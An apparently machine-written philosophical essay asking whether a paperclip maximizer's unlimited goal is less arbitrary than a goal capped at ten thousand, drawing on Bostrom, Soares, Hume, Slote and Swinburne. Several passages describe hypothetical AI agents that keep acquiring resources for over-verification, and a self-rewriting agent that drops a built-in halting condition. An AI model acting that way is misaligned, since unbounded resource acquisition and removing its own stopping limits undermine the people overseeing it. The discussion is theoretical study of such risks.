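# Whether maximizing without limit is any less arbitrary than a capped goal

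## The two goals and the charge of arbitrariness

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an agent, usually an artificial intelligence, that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), its best-known user, discusses it in *The Superintelligent Will* to show how different a mind's goals can be from human ones. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, so a very intelligent machine could care only about the number of paperclips in its future light cone, meaning all the space and time it can still affect.

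A more modest agent wants ten thousand paperclips, but it can give no reason for wanting that number rather than nine thousand or a million. A factory manager with the same target could point to a customer's order, because she wants the paperclips for the sake of something else. For the agent, they are a terminal goal, something it wants for its own sake, so it has no such reason for the number. The number therefore looks arbitrary, and one might expect an agent that examined its goals to drop it and want as many paperclips as possible.

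The tu quoque ("you too") reply is that the maximizer can't say why more paperclips are always better either. If lack of justification counts against "ten thousand", it counts equally against "as many as possible". This report calls that the parity argument. Whether it works depends a good deal on what "arbitrary" means, but the two goals have to be specified first, since "get ten thousand paperclips" can describe at least three different goals.

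### Writing the goals down

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The usual reason for describing an agent this way is that an agent whose preferences fit no such function will waste its resources. *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, gives the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. That person will spend a lot of money traveling in a circle. But avoiding this waste only requires consistent preferences, which an agent can have whether it wants ten thousand paperclips or as many as possible.

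Let X be the number of paperclips that exist in the end. The uncapped goal is then u = X, and each further paperclip adds one unit of utility, whether it is the tenth or the ten-billionth. For the capped goal there are three natural candidates. (The expression min(X, 10,000) means whichever of the two numbers is smaller.)

| Goal | Utility function | Utility at 5,000 | at 10,000 | at 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
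| Uncapped | u = X | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| Capped, as a step | u = 1 if X ≥ 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Capped, with partial credit | u = min(X, 10,000) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exactly ten thousand | u = 1 if X = 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the step reading, the 10,001st paperclip is worth nothing, and the agent is indifferent to whether it exists. The same is true with partial credit, where the agent differs only in valuing progress below the target; the step agent regards 9,999 paperclips as no better than none. On the exact reading, the extra paperclip turns complete success into complete failure, so the agent would melt it down. Strictly speaking, this last goal has no cap, if a cap is a point past which more paperclips make no difference, because going past 10,000 counts as failure. A request for ten thousand of something can be read this way, though few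 people who make one mean it.

In the comments under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed a looser version, with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Stating this goal takes two numbers, while the step takes one. The same reader pointed out that a goal can have bounded utility without having a cap. For example, u = X/(X + 1), where X is the number of paperclips, equals one half at one paperclip and 10,000/10,001 at ten thousand, but never reaches 1. Each additional paperclip adds some utility, so the goal is uncapped, though an agent with it will take much less interest in small chances of enormous numbers.

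### Why a capped agent keeps working

Capping an agent's goal does not imply that the agent will stop acting once it reaches the cap.

An agent seldom knows for sure what its actions will bring about, so the standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, agents with the four goals make different choices about gambles. Given a choice between 10,000 paperclips for certain and a 1% chance of two million (otherwise none), the agent with u = X takes the gamble, since 1% of two million is 20,000. All three versions of the ten-thousand agent refuse it. Given a choice between 5,000 for certain and a 10% chance of 10,000, the partial-credit agent takes the 5,000, but the step agent gambles, because 5,000 paperclips are worth nothing to it.

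With the step function the sum has only one term that is not zero:

E[u] = 1 × P(X ≥ 10,000) + 0 × P(X < 10,000) = P(X ≥ 10,000).

The step agent still maximizes the probability that it has met its target, and it can nearly always do something to raise that probability a little.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates the point with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A broom that has spare resources and is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full will keep fetching water to raise that confidence, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares stresses that nobody gave the broom a point per bucket. Its score was capped from the start, and the open-endedness came from the instruction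 to maximize the expected score.

Bostrom makes the same point with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The problem is over-verification. After making them, the agent can test whether they meet the specifications, test again in case the first test was faulty, and keep acquiring resources for more tests.

Besides checking, the step agent can make spares to become more confident that it has reached its goal. If each paperclip independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a dud, and the agent cannot tell which are duds, then making exactly 10,000 gives it about a 1 in 22,000 chance that all of them are good. If it makes 10,010, the chance of having at least 10,000 good ones is about 58%. With 10,020 it is 99.8%, and with 10,030 the risk of falling short is below one in ten million. The step agent therefore makes the 10,001st paperclip and a good many after it, though it does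 not value a surplus for its own sake. An agent that wants exactly 10,000 cannot use spares this way, so it has to rely on inspection and counting.

Bostrom claims only that the agent keeps testing if doing so has no relevant drawback and no other action has higher expected utility. He also grants that the returns diminish steeply. A person stops recounting because they have other things to do. The agent in the example has no other goals, so the only drawbacks that matter to it are those that endanger the paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's later book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make large investments less attractive. That seems right, but a deadline would limit an agent with either goal. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday has no more use for wire on Saturday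 than one that wants ten thousand by Friday.

One could also try to write the stopping point into the goal. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post that starts from Bostrom's 32 paperclips, considers an agent whose goal is to succeed with probability p, for some p below 1. The worry is that the agent would keep checking, now to make certain that it is p certain. The post answers that a built-in halting condition requires the agent to be p certain, but not to know that it is. A reader replied that an agent able to rewrite itself would probably not keep such a condition. Even if it did, the goal would now include a second number, and choosing 99.9% for p is as open to the charge of arbitrariness as choosing ten thousand for the cap.

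A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. It can look like the partial-credit agent, but its limit applies to expected utility rather than to utility itself. A comment under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, offered a gamble that yields 10^101 paperclips with probability 10^-100. The expected number is ten, so the satisficer would accept the gamble even though it is almost certain to lose. An agent that maximizes the expectation of min(X, 9) would much rather just make nine paperclips. The capped goals discussed here all have the cap inside the utility function, and agents with these goals fully maximize that function. A satisficer doesn't maximize, though it would lose nothing by becoming a maximizer.

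Effort, then, is not what separates the two goals. A little algebra shows what does. For any whole number of paperclips, the expected number equals a sum of probabilities:

E[X] = P(X ≥ 1) + P(X ≥ 2) + P(X ≥ 3) + …

The uncapped agent maximizes the infinite sum. The partial-credit agent maximizes the same sum stopped after the ten-thousandth term. The step agent maximizes only the ten-thousandth term, and the agent that wants exactly ten thousand maximizes that term minus the next one. All four maximize as hard as they can. The dispute is about the shape of the utility function, and to ask "why ten thousand?" is to ask why the sum should stop there.

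### What "arbitrary" can mean

In its broadest sense, "arbitrary" means that nothing justifies the goal. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of arguments about whether it is rational to care when pleasures and pains occur, Podgorski (2025) calls a difference between two things arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. He notes that tastes are not arbitrary by this test, because liking the taste of chocolate better is a reason to prefer it to vanilla. Neither paperclip agent can use that defence, because each is stipulated to want paperclips and not the enjoyment of having them. On a view Podgorski traces to David Hume, there are no reasons for basic preferences at all. If Hume is right, neither goal is justified, but that is not a defect in either.

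A narrower complaint is about the number. One could replace 10,000 with 9,999 or 10,001 and have a goal of exactly the same form. Such a number is a free parameter. The literature shows how free it is: Bostrom uses 32, the reading-group notes use ten, the satisficer post uses nine, and no argument in any of them would change if they swapped. The formula u = X contains no such number, at least on the surface. (What counts as one paperclip is another matter; the LessWrong post *but what if we actually want to maximize paperclips* asks whether they should be nano-scale or the size of planets.)

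Philosophers who discuss irrational desires often mean desires that draw a line between cases that are alike in every way that matters. The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. The blog post *examples of irrational desires* (2007) adds the Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about people's suffering only if they are less than a mile away, and says that both fail to treat like cases alike. The capped goal can easily look arbitrary in the same way, since the 10,001st paperclip has the same wire and bends as the 10,000th and differs only in its place in the count.

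The analogy is imperfect because the man with the Tuesday indifference discounts particular pains, whereas the capped agent would accept any ten thousand paperclips and cares about the total. Podgorski also doubts that a preference is at fault merely because it rests on something outside its object. That a pain is my child's is not an intrinsic feature of the pain, yet it hardly seems irrational to care more about it for that reason. So the claim that the cap draws an arbitrary line needs an argument beyond the fact that two paperclips look the same.

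A goal can be open to one of these complaints without being open to the others. The factory manager's target contains a number that could have been different, but the customer's order justifies it. In the discussion below *examples of irrational desires*, its author likewise accepts that people must sometimes settle arbitrarily on a means to their ends, and objects only to arbitrariness in the ends themselves. The parity argument concerns justification. Even if it fully succeeds, the capped goal still contains a number that u = X lacks. But pointing to that number doesn't give anybody a reason to want paperclips without limit. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from one side using the first sense of "arbitrary" while the other uses the second or third.

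### What the comparison is for

Suppose that "as many as possible" does turn out to be the simpler goal. What follows depends on why one wanted to know.

A goal's simplicity makes it better justified only if simplicity is itself a reason to hold a terminal goal. A commenter on *examples of irrational desires* argued that if it is more rational to extend one's concern from six days of the week to seven, then by the same reasoning one should extend it to all people, all organisms, all emotions, and so on, until one arrives at the simplest preference, which ranks every outcome equally. The author replied that some distinctions, such as the one between happiness and misery, have normative weight and others do not. That may well be so, but it would mean that preferences are justified by the weight of the distinctions they draw rather than by their simplicity.

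Someone who builds AI systems may be asking which goal training tends to produce. This is a causal question, and training could be more likely to produce a particular goal even if nothing justifies that goal. Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like values. His claim is about deliberate design and may not apply to a process of trial and selection. Soares's example of such a process is evolution, which selected for one very simple thing, genetic fitness, and produced creatures who want love, justice, good food and much else.

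Bostrom separates the question of which goal an agent would keep if it examined its own goals from the question of whether that goal is justified. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and he takes no stand on whether Parfit's man is irrational, since the man could plan very well around his Tuesdays. An intelligent agent in this sense has a reason to leave its terminal goals alone, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. MIRI's talk gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want murders to happen and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to commit them. Bostrom lists exceptions, one of which involves simplicity. If storing or processing part of a utility function takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that the part will ever make a difference, the agent has reason to delete it. The agent would then have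 a simpler goal, but it would have deleted the part to save memory or computing time, without any view on whether the simpler goal was less arbitrary.

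## The case that both goals are equally unjustified

The parity argument can be set out in five steps.

1. An agent does not hold a terminal goal for the sake of anything else it wants.
2. So it cannot justify a terminal goal by pointing to something else it wants.
3. "Get ten thousand paperclips" and "get as many paperclips as possible" are both terminal goals for the agents that have them.
4. If the lack of such a justification counts against one terminal goal, it counts equally against any other that lacks it.
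5. So it counts against the uncapped goal exactly as much as against the capped one.

The first three steps are close to being definitions. Most of the disagreement is about the word "equally" in the fourth.

### Where the reasons run out

The argument is strongest as a point about chains of reasons. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. Hume thinks every such chain must end in something the person wants for its own sake.

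The capped agent makes its 6,000th paperclip to get to ten thousand, and the uncapped agent makes its 6,000th to have one more. Neither has a further reason for its goal, so neither chain of reasons is longer than the other. Although "more is always better" sounds like a general principle, it only restates the formula u = X in words and gives no reason to have the uncapped goal.

A much stronger claim also puts the two goals on a par. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger need not be making either mistake. The same is true of both paperclip agents, so by this test neither goal is unreasonable.

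This argument is very short, but its premise commits us to a lot. By the same test, Parfit's man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays is not irrational, so anyone who thinks he is must reject the premise. The parity argument works without that premise, because its fourth step covers only what follows if a missing justification is a fault. Someone who thinks reason can condemn terminal goals could accept all five steps and condemn both goals.

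Those who think both goals are equally unjustified can also cite Bostrom, the best-known user of the paperclip maximizer example. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives making as many paperclips as possible as its example of a "completely arbitrary" goal. He wasn't comparing it with a capped goal, so the remark supports the claim that the maximizer's goal is unjustified, but not the claim that both goals are equally unjustified.

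The paperclip example makes the claim that both goals are equally unjustified look more general than it is. Hardly anyone thinks a paperclip is worth having for its own sake, so neither agent's goal has any justification. Suppose instead that X is the number of people cured of a painful disease. If a cure is good because it ends someone's pain, that reason applies to the 10,001st patient as much as to the 10,000th. Someone who wanted ten thousand cures and didn't care about any more would have to explain how the next patient was different, so the capped goal lacks the justification that the uncapped goal has.

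For other ends, wanting more makes no sense. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* gives the example of salvation, which is exactly sufficient for the saint who wants it. (Among means, its example is boots, since nobody wants two pairs for climbing one mountain.) The essay finds this a strange attitude to attribute to people designing a society's institutions, but grants that the attitude itself is not irrational. The limit comes from what salvation is, so the saint did not have to pick a number. Paperclips are unlike both cures and salvation. A single paperclip has no value that would carry over to the next, and a collection of ten thousand is no more complete than one of nine thousand.

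### Is maximizing the default?

A defender of the maximizer might argue that rational agents get as much as they can, so only stopping at a cap needs justification. Several philosophers reject this argument, but they dispute different parts of it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) discusses the idea of a dominant end, an aim that takes absolute precedence over all of a person's other aims, and he understands its appeal. Someone planning a holiday may want to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, and have no common measure for deciding between Rome and Paris. If all her aims served a single end, she could choose by working out which trip served it better. Ignatius of Loyola treated serving God as such an end. He held that one should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as it furthered that end.

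Rawls thinks it is obviously fanatical to subordinate everything to one definite end, such as wealth or political power. He concedes that doing so breaks no principle of rational choice, but "it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad," and it disfigures the self "for the sake of system". He makes much the same charge against the hedonist whose single end is maximizing pleasure, even though hedonism might seem to escape it because people find pleasure in so many different things.

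If Rawls is right, a set of aims can be orderly without being reasonable. But his objection is to having only one end, so it also applies to an agent that wants ten thousand paperclips. A cap would make a difference if the agent had other aims to pursue after reaching it. Even then, an agent that gave its target absolute priority might never pursue them, because it would still be checking its count. Rawls also bases his argument on the variety of human aims, which the agent in the thought experiment lacks by stipulation.

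According to Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Rawls, like his utilitarian opponents, assumes that it is irrational not to seek one's own greatest good. Slote rejects this assumption. In his example, you are at the office in mid-afternoon, a few hours after a good lunch, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside your desk. You would enjoy a candy bar, and you aren't dieting, too busy, or worried about spoiling your dinner, but you don't take one because you are fine as you are.

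The same thing happens with higher stakes in a fairy tale, when the hero uses his single wish to ask for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. We can suppose that he keeps to this request when the wish-granter asks whether he would like more. Slote's third case is a man selling his house who has a firm offer he considers good enough. His agent points out that he could wait a few days at no risk and might get a better one, but he accepts immediately. Economists had mostly applied the word "satisficing" to people who don't look for something better. Slote's moderate person turns down something she admits would be better for her, and Slote thinks this need not be irrational.

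The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that such a person has a reason to choose moderate wealth, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. The maximizer's objection to the capped agent is nearly the same. Slote answers, first, that rationality doesn't always require a reason for taking one option rather than another. Arthur Balfour, the British politician, is supposed to have spent twenty minutes deciding between two equally good staircases, when he could have taken either. This is an odd answer about wealth, since by Slote's own account the two fortunes are not equally good for the person choosing. It works better for the paperclip agent. Under the utility function min(X, 10,000), ten thousand paperclips and twenty thousand are equally good, so the agent needs no reason to prefer one to the other.

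Slote also answers that the moderate person does have a reason, which is that great wealth is much more than she needs. He accepts that this reason will never persuade a maximizer. To show that it persuades other people, he gives an example in which nobody's welfare is at stake. Given a choice between one and two free copies of the morning paper, many of us would take one, even if the second were no trouble to carry or throw away.

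But this reason doesn't apply to the paperclip agent. The man in the fairy tale can work out roughly what a comfortable life costs, and the man selling his house can look at what he paid for it and what houses cost where he is going. The agent "needs" ten thousand paperclips only in the sense that it wants that many. Slote makes a good case that having some limit is not irrational, but his argument doesn't justify setting the limit at ten thousand in particular.

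Slote doesn't claim that maximizing is irrational. He criticizes the character of people who always want the best for themselves, who he says seem "needy and grasping". His later book *Beyond Optimizing* argues more generally that the usual arguments for maximizing do not adequately support it. So he puts maximizing and settling for enough roughly on a par, at least for people, since he considers neither a failure of reason.

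### The replies to Slote

Many philosophers and economists think that settling for less makes sense only as part of a larger plan to do as well as possible. Slote acknowledges this as the main alternative to his own view in *Two Views of Satisficing*, the opening chapter of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a 2004 collection edited by the philosopher Michael Byron. Metapsychology's reviewer lists four contributors who deny that satisficing can be rational in itself: Byron, James Dreier, David Schmidtz and Jan Narveson.

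*Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't* (Dreier, 2004) says that the examples in the satisficing literature always strike its author as examples of something else, which a defender of maximizing could accept. Dreier imagines Hannah, who wants the best price for her house but can't wait indefinitely. She decides in advance to take the first bid above $200,000, so she will accept an offer of $205,000 on the first day. Her threshold is a way to do well in limited time, and she wouldn't need it if she could see all the future bids at once.

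Slote designed his seller to differ from Hannah, in that the seller would lose nothing by waiting. Dreier draws a deeper objection to such cases from the foundations of decision theory. Claiming that someone rationally chooses the less good option requires an account of what is good for her that doesn't already depend on what she should aim at, and Dreier thinks defenders of rational satisficing have no such account. *We Are Optimizers* argues that if Slote simply lowers the standard for rationality, calling a choice rational has little normative value. If a defender of satisficing instead finds some special value in the modest option, then that option is best in that respect, and the person choosing it is optimizing after all.

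Slote anticipated part of this. He says that a person who gives her life for others acts on her strongest preference, but nobody concludes that she was pursuing her own greatest good. What people want can differ from what is good for them. That seems a fair reply in the human case, but it doesn't work for the paperclip agents, because in the thought experiment they have no welfare apart from their utility functions.

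But Dreier's objection doesn't undermine the capped goal. If we can't separate what is good for an agent from what it aims at, then for an agent with u = min(X, 10,000), no outcome is better than ten thousand paperclips, so the agent isn't settling for less. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* contrasts two people who sometimes take less than they could. Suzy doesn't care about getting as much of the good as she can, and "good enough" gets her what she really wants. Mary does care, and takes less only when getting more would mean giving up something else she cares about. The capped agent resembles Suzy in its attitude to paperclips, but it does care about getting as much utility as it can.

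Standard decision theory requires agents to maximize expected utility, but the shape of an agent's utility function depends on the agent's preferences. The capped agent already maximizes expected utility, so the arguments of Slote's critics don't count against the cap.

### Two arbitrary elements against one

Parity is therefore a good reply to a maximizer that demands a justification for the capped goal. The maximizer can't justify its own goal either, and it can't claim that rationality requires that goal. But showing that both goals lack a justification doesn't supply one for the capped goal, and the capped agent learns nothing about why it wants ten thousand.

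The maximizer also has a better objection. It can concede that neither agent has a reason to want paperclips rather than staples, but argue that the capped agent also has no reason to set its cap at ten thousand rather than nine thousand. On this view, the capped goal has two arbitrary elements, while the maximizer's has one.

If both agents value each of the first ten thousand paperclips at one unit of utility, the uncapped agent needs no new assumption to want the next one. The partial-credit agent must add the assumption that the 10,001st is worth nothing. The earlier steps of the parity argument establish that neither agent can justify its goal, but this extra assumption means the two goals are not equally unjustified.

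A defender of the cap might reply that there are other ways of being simple. Slote notes that turning down more than one needs resembles a scientist's reluctance to assume more than a theory requires, though he puts little weight on the analogy. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Byron describes a rule of choosing so as to be satisfied whatever happens, and points out that it is simpler than maximizing in one way, since it ignores probabilities. Neither point helps the capped agent much, because its behavior is hardly simple when it makes spares and recounts them, and it weighs outcomes by their probabilities just as the maximizer does.

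A more serious rejoinder is that "always more" is itself a choice. There are many forms that a goal about paperclips could take:

| Form of the goal | What the agent wants | Number left to choose |
|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | The largest total | None |
| As few as possible | Ideally, no paperclips at all | None |
| Highest average | The most paperclips per planet, say | None, but a unit to average over |
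| At least N | A total of N or more | N |
| Exactly N | A total of N and no other | N |
| A share of what is possible | For example, 90% of the most it could make | The percentage |

The last form of the argument adapts an idea from *satisficing and substantive values* (2014), which distinguishes two kinds of satisficing. The absolute kind requires an agent to do all it can while things are below a threshold, and nothing once they are above it. The comparative kind requires some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent could make, however good or bad things already are. An uncapped goal can be seen as the comparative kind with the percentage set at 100%. That number may be less arbitrary than 90% because it is at the end of the scale, but 0% is also at an end, so this alone doesn't justify choosing 100%.

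Pointing out that both agents have chosen a form for their goal isn't enough to show that the goals are equally arbitrary. Both agents have also chosen paperclips, and the capped agent has chosen a number besides. Counting the form therefore brings the capped agent's choices from two to three and the maximizer's from one to two, which still leaves the maximizer with one fewer.

The rejoinder does better if it questions the scoring. Take the earlier sum of probabilities, P(X ≥ 1) + P(X ≥ 2) and so on, and give each term a weight equal to the utility that the corresponding paperclip adds. Each goal then becomes a list of weights, for example:

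- As many as possible: 1, 1, 1, … without end.
- At least ten thousand, with partial credit: ten thousand 1s, then 0 forever.
- As few as possible: −1, −1, −1, … without end.

Every one of these agents has filled in an infinite list, and none has made fewer choices than another. The lists do differ in regularity, since the maximizer's never changes and the partial-credit agent's changes once, at a point nobody can explain. But how many arbitrary elements that difference amounts to depends on how one decides goals should be written down.

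Regularity also doesn't single out "as many as possible", because the list for "as few as possible" is just as regular. Richard Swinburne and Derek Parfit have both treated a particular finite number as more in need of explanation than either zero or no limit, but a rule of that kind allows an agent to replace its number with either one. Moving upwards seems natural for an agent that wants at least ten thousand paperclips, because it never prefers fewer. An agent that wants exactly ten thousand prefers more when it is below that number and fewer when it is above, so if it gave up the number, its old goal would give it no reason to choose one direction over the other.

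A list in which every weight is 0 is even more regular. An agent with this list doesn't care how many paperclips there are, so it doesn't have to justify a particular number or a preference for paperclips over staples. If having only one arbitrary element makes the maximizer's goal better than a goal with two, having no goal at all should be better still.

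## The case that an unlimited goal is less arbitrary

There are two main arguments that the maximizer's goal is less arbitrary than the capped one. The first is that a finite limit needs explaining, while the absence of a limit does not. The second is that the 10,001st paperclip is just like the 10,000th, so an agent has no grounds for wanting only the 10,000th. The arguments are distinct, because a goal can be arbitrary by one standard but not the other.

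### Why a limit might need explaining

The fullest statement of the first argument comes from the philosophy of religion. Richard Swinburne has argued for many years that God probably made the universe, largely because he thinks this is the simplest explanation. Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, illustrates the role of simplicity with three pages from an ancient library, all in similar handwriting and apparently part of one philosophical argument. One person may have written them, or three philosophers with similar handwriting may have thought of the same argument independently, and a different page of each copy survived. Both hypotheses predict what we found, but the first is obviously more probable, and Swinburne thinks that is because it is simpler.

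Swinburne needs to rule out a god with enormous but limited power, who might have made the universe just as well. He relies on the general principle that a hypothesis giving something an infinite amount of a property is simpler than one giving it a large finite amount. In a passage of *The Existence of God* that Internet Infidels' *Revisiting Infinity* quotes, he compares unlimited power to a particle's having zero mass rather than 0.34127 of some unit. He thinks zero and infinity are neat, whereas a finite limitation "cries out for an explanation" of why it is that limit and no other.

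One could make much the same argument against capping a paperclip goal at ten thousand. But Swinburne's principle has drawn heavy criticism, and some of the objections matter more for goals than for claims about God.

Swinburne supports the principle partly with a test of mathematical simplicity. One number is simpler than another if you can understand it without understanding the other, but not vice versa. He says you can understand 4 without knowing about 5, but can only understand 5 as 4 + 1. Similarly, we can understand "unlimited" without thinking of any particular large number. Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne, the existence of God, and principle P*, argues that this does not support the principle. One can also understand a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, without understanding infinity, so by Swinburne's test neither is simpler than the other. Miller (2015), in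 *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, tries to rescue the principle but concedes that this objection has considerable force. The objection is even stronger for the paperclip agent, since ten thousand is much easier to understand than a googolplex.

Gwiazda also points out that Swinburne elsewhere seems to treat zero and one as equally simple. If zero is also as simple as infinity, then so is one, and a god with one unit of power should be as simple a hypothesis as an omnipotent God. Miller replies that such a weak being could hardly have created the universe, so this hypothesis explains less even if it is equally simple.

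That reply may work for gods, but it doesn't extend to goals, because a goal doesn't have to explain anything. An agent that wants at least one paperclip has a capped goal, and by this reasoning that goal is as simple as the maximizer's. It can even be stated without a number, as "there should be paperclips". Someone who wants tigers not to die out has roughly this kind of goal, and nobody would ask why she settled on one tiger. So even if an agent has to give up a target of ten thousand paperclips because the number is arbitrary, it doesn't follow that it should want as many as possible, since it could just want there to be some.

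Other objections concern infinity itself, and these don't weaken the case for the maximizer. The Internet Infidels writer complains that an object with infinite velocity would be everywhere on its path at once, which is hardly easier to understand than being in one place. Miller mentions a related worry about which infinity describes God's knowledge, since mathematicians recognize infinitely many sizes of infinity. He prefers to call God's attributes limitless rather than infinite. The maximizer's goal can also be called limitless, because the formula u = X doesn't include infinity and gives every finite pile of paperclips a finite utility.

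### Evidence from the history of science

Swinburne also claims that scientists have preferred zero and infinite values. Medieval thinkers believed that light travelled infinitely fast, Newton's followers treated gravity as instantaneous, and physicists give the photon zero mass rather than a tiny one. In each case, he says, a finite value would have fitted the observations equally well.

Bradley (2002), in *The fine-tuning argument*, finds other explanations for all three. People may have thought that light was instantaneous because it looks instantaneous. Galileo has a follower of Aristotle argue that we see the flash of distant artillery immediately but hear the shot only later. Treating gravity as instantaneous made the movements of the planets easier to calculate. Laplace, the leading Newtonian after Newton, tried to test whether gravity acted with a delay, and concluded only that it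 was either instantaneous or much faster than light. As for the photon, any mass above zero would contradict special relativity, because light would then be at rest from some points of view, and the theory requires it to have the same speed from all of them.

I would not put much weight on either side's historical examples, since three cases are too few to show what scientists in general prefer. But Bradley's explanation of the gravity case is worth remembering, because a formula's being easy to calculate with is neither evidence that it is true nor a reason to want what it describes.

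Bradley's three replies to the claim that limits especially need explaining are more persuasive. First, whether a theory raises a question has no particular bearing on whether it is true. Fundamental physics gives the speed of light a definite value, and people will wonder why it has that value. Second, even if raising questions were a defect, it would not be a defect of simplicity, which means postulating few kinds of thing, making few assumptions and using simple mathematics. Third, unlimited power also raises the question of why it should exist at all. Bradley admits that this last reply looks like a debating point but considers it a serious objection.

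This third reply is the parity argument in a different setting. The natural response is to count the questions. If God's power is finite, one can ask why it isn't greater and why it isn't less, but if it is unlimited, one can only ask why it isn't less. Similarly, the agent that wants ten thousand paperclips faces two questions, and the maximizer faces one. Miller objects that "Why isn't it less?" stands for infinitely many questions, one for each smaller amount, so both hypotheses raise infinitely many, and counting them favors neither.

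Miller suggests that crying out for explanation is the same thing as being improbable. For example, a poker player who gets a royal flush in every hand needs explaining in a way that one who gets ordinary hands doesn't. If this is right, we can't use the need for an explanation to show that a limit is improbable, because we would first need some other reason to think so.

### Cut-off curves and exceptionless laws

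Miller offers two such reasons, one from mathematics and one from science.

As x shrinks towards zero, the curve y = 1/x climbs without limit. Miller imagines a similar curve that follows it up to some great height, then bends away, meets an axis and stops. The second curve would need a much more complicated formula. He makes a similar point about series. The first n terms of a series that starts with a and multiplies by r each time add up to a(1 − r^n)/(1 − r). If r is between 0 and 1 and the series never stops, the formula simplifies to a/(1 − r). For example, the first twenty terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … come to about 1.999998, and the whole series comes to 2. Miller grants that some series are neater if they stop at a particular point.

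The partial-credit goal, u = min(X, 10,000), closely resembles Miller's interrupted curve, since it follows the line u = X for ten thousand paperclips and then goes flat. But his examples count against cutting something off, and an agent's utility can have a limit without a cut-off. The curve y = 1/x, for example, approaches zero as x grows but never reaches it. Turning it upside down and shifting it gives 1 − 1/(X + 1), which equals X/(X + 1), the earlier bounded but uncapped goal. The series is an even clearer case. An agent that valued each paperclip half as much as the one before would always want more, yet its utility could never exceed twice the value of the first. So these examples favour a goal that never stops over one that does, but they don't favour unlimited utility.

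Miller puts more weight on scientific laws. Compare the hypothesis that all protons have the same charge with the hypothesis that all protons except one do. Call them h₀ and h₁, and let e be the evidence, which is that every proton we have examined had the usual charge. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(h₀ | e) / P(h₁ | e) = [P(e | h₀) / P(e | h₁)] × [P(h₀) / P(h₁)].

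The term on the left is how much more probable h₀ is than h₁ after we take the evidence into account. The first ratio on the right is almost exactly 1, because even if there were one odd proton in the universe, we would almost certainly have missed it. Scientists are far more confident in h₀, so they must have thought it far more probable before looking at any evidence, even though h₁ could be true in an enormous number of ways, one for each proton that could be the odd one out. Miller uses this to answer Mark Wynn, who had objected that there are many ways for a designer of the world to be finite and only one way to be infinite. Miller concludes that a law without exceptions has a kind of simplicity that a law with even one exception lacks, and that a God who can do everything has this simplicity too.

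The maximizer's goal can be read as a law of this kind: every paperclip adds one unit of utility. The capped agent's version has an exception for every paperclip after the ten-thousandth. This resembles another of Miller's examples, the invented colour "grue". Something is grue if people observe it before a certain date and it is green, or if they observe it only later and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but people expect the next one to be green. A change in the value of paperclips after ten thousand looks about as contrived as a change of colour at a date.

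Gwiazda had also objected, in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009), that Swinburne's God doesn't have unlimited knowledge, because Swinburne believes that a perfectly free person can't know in advance everything he will choose. Miller answers that "all As are Bs" can be a simple law even if the As are only part of some larger class, and that a restriction makes a law less simple only if the restriction itself needs explaining and every available explanation is contrived. On this view, God's freedom explains the gap in his knowledge, so the gap doesn't make Swinburne's hypothesis less simple.

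By that standard, the factory manager's target is fine because the customer's order explains it, but the paperclip agent's cap isn't, because it has no such explanation. I think both conclusions are right, but we reached them by asking whether there was a reason for the number, and calling the cap an exception added nothing.

### Hypotheses can be true and goals cannot

Suppose Miller is right about laws and gods. The maximizer still needs the argument to work for goals.

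Scientists who prefer exceptionless laws expect that preference to make them right more often. If a single proton turned out to have a different charge, h₀ would be false. But nothing an agent could discover about paperclips would make its goal false, whether it maximizes them without limit or considers the 10,001st worthless. So preferring simple goals lacks the main benefit of preferring simple hypotheses.

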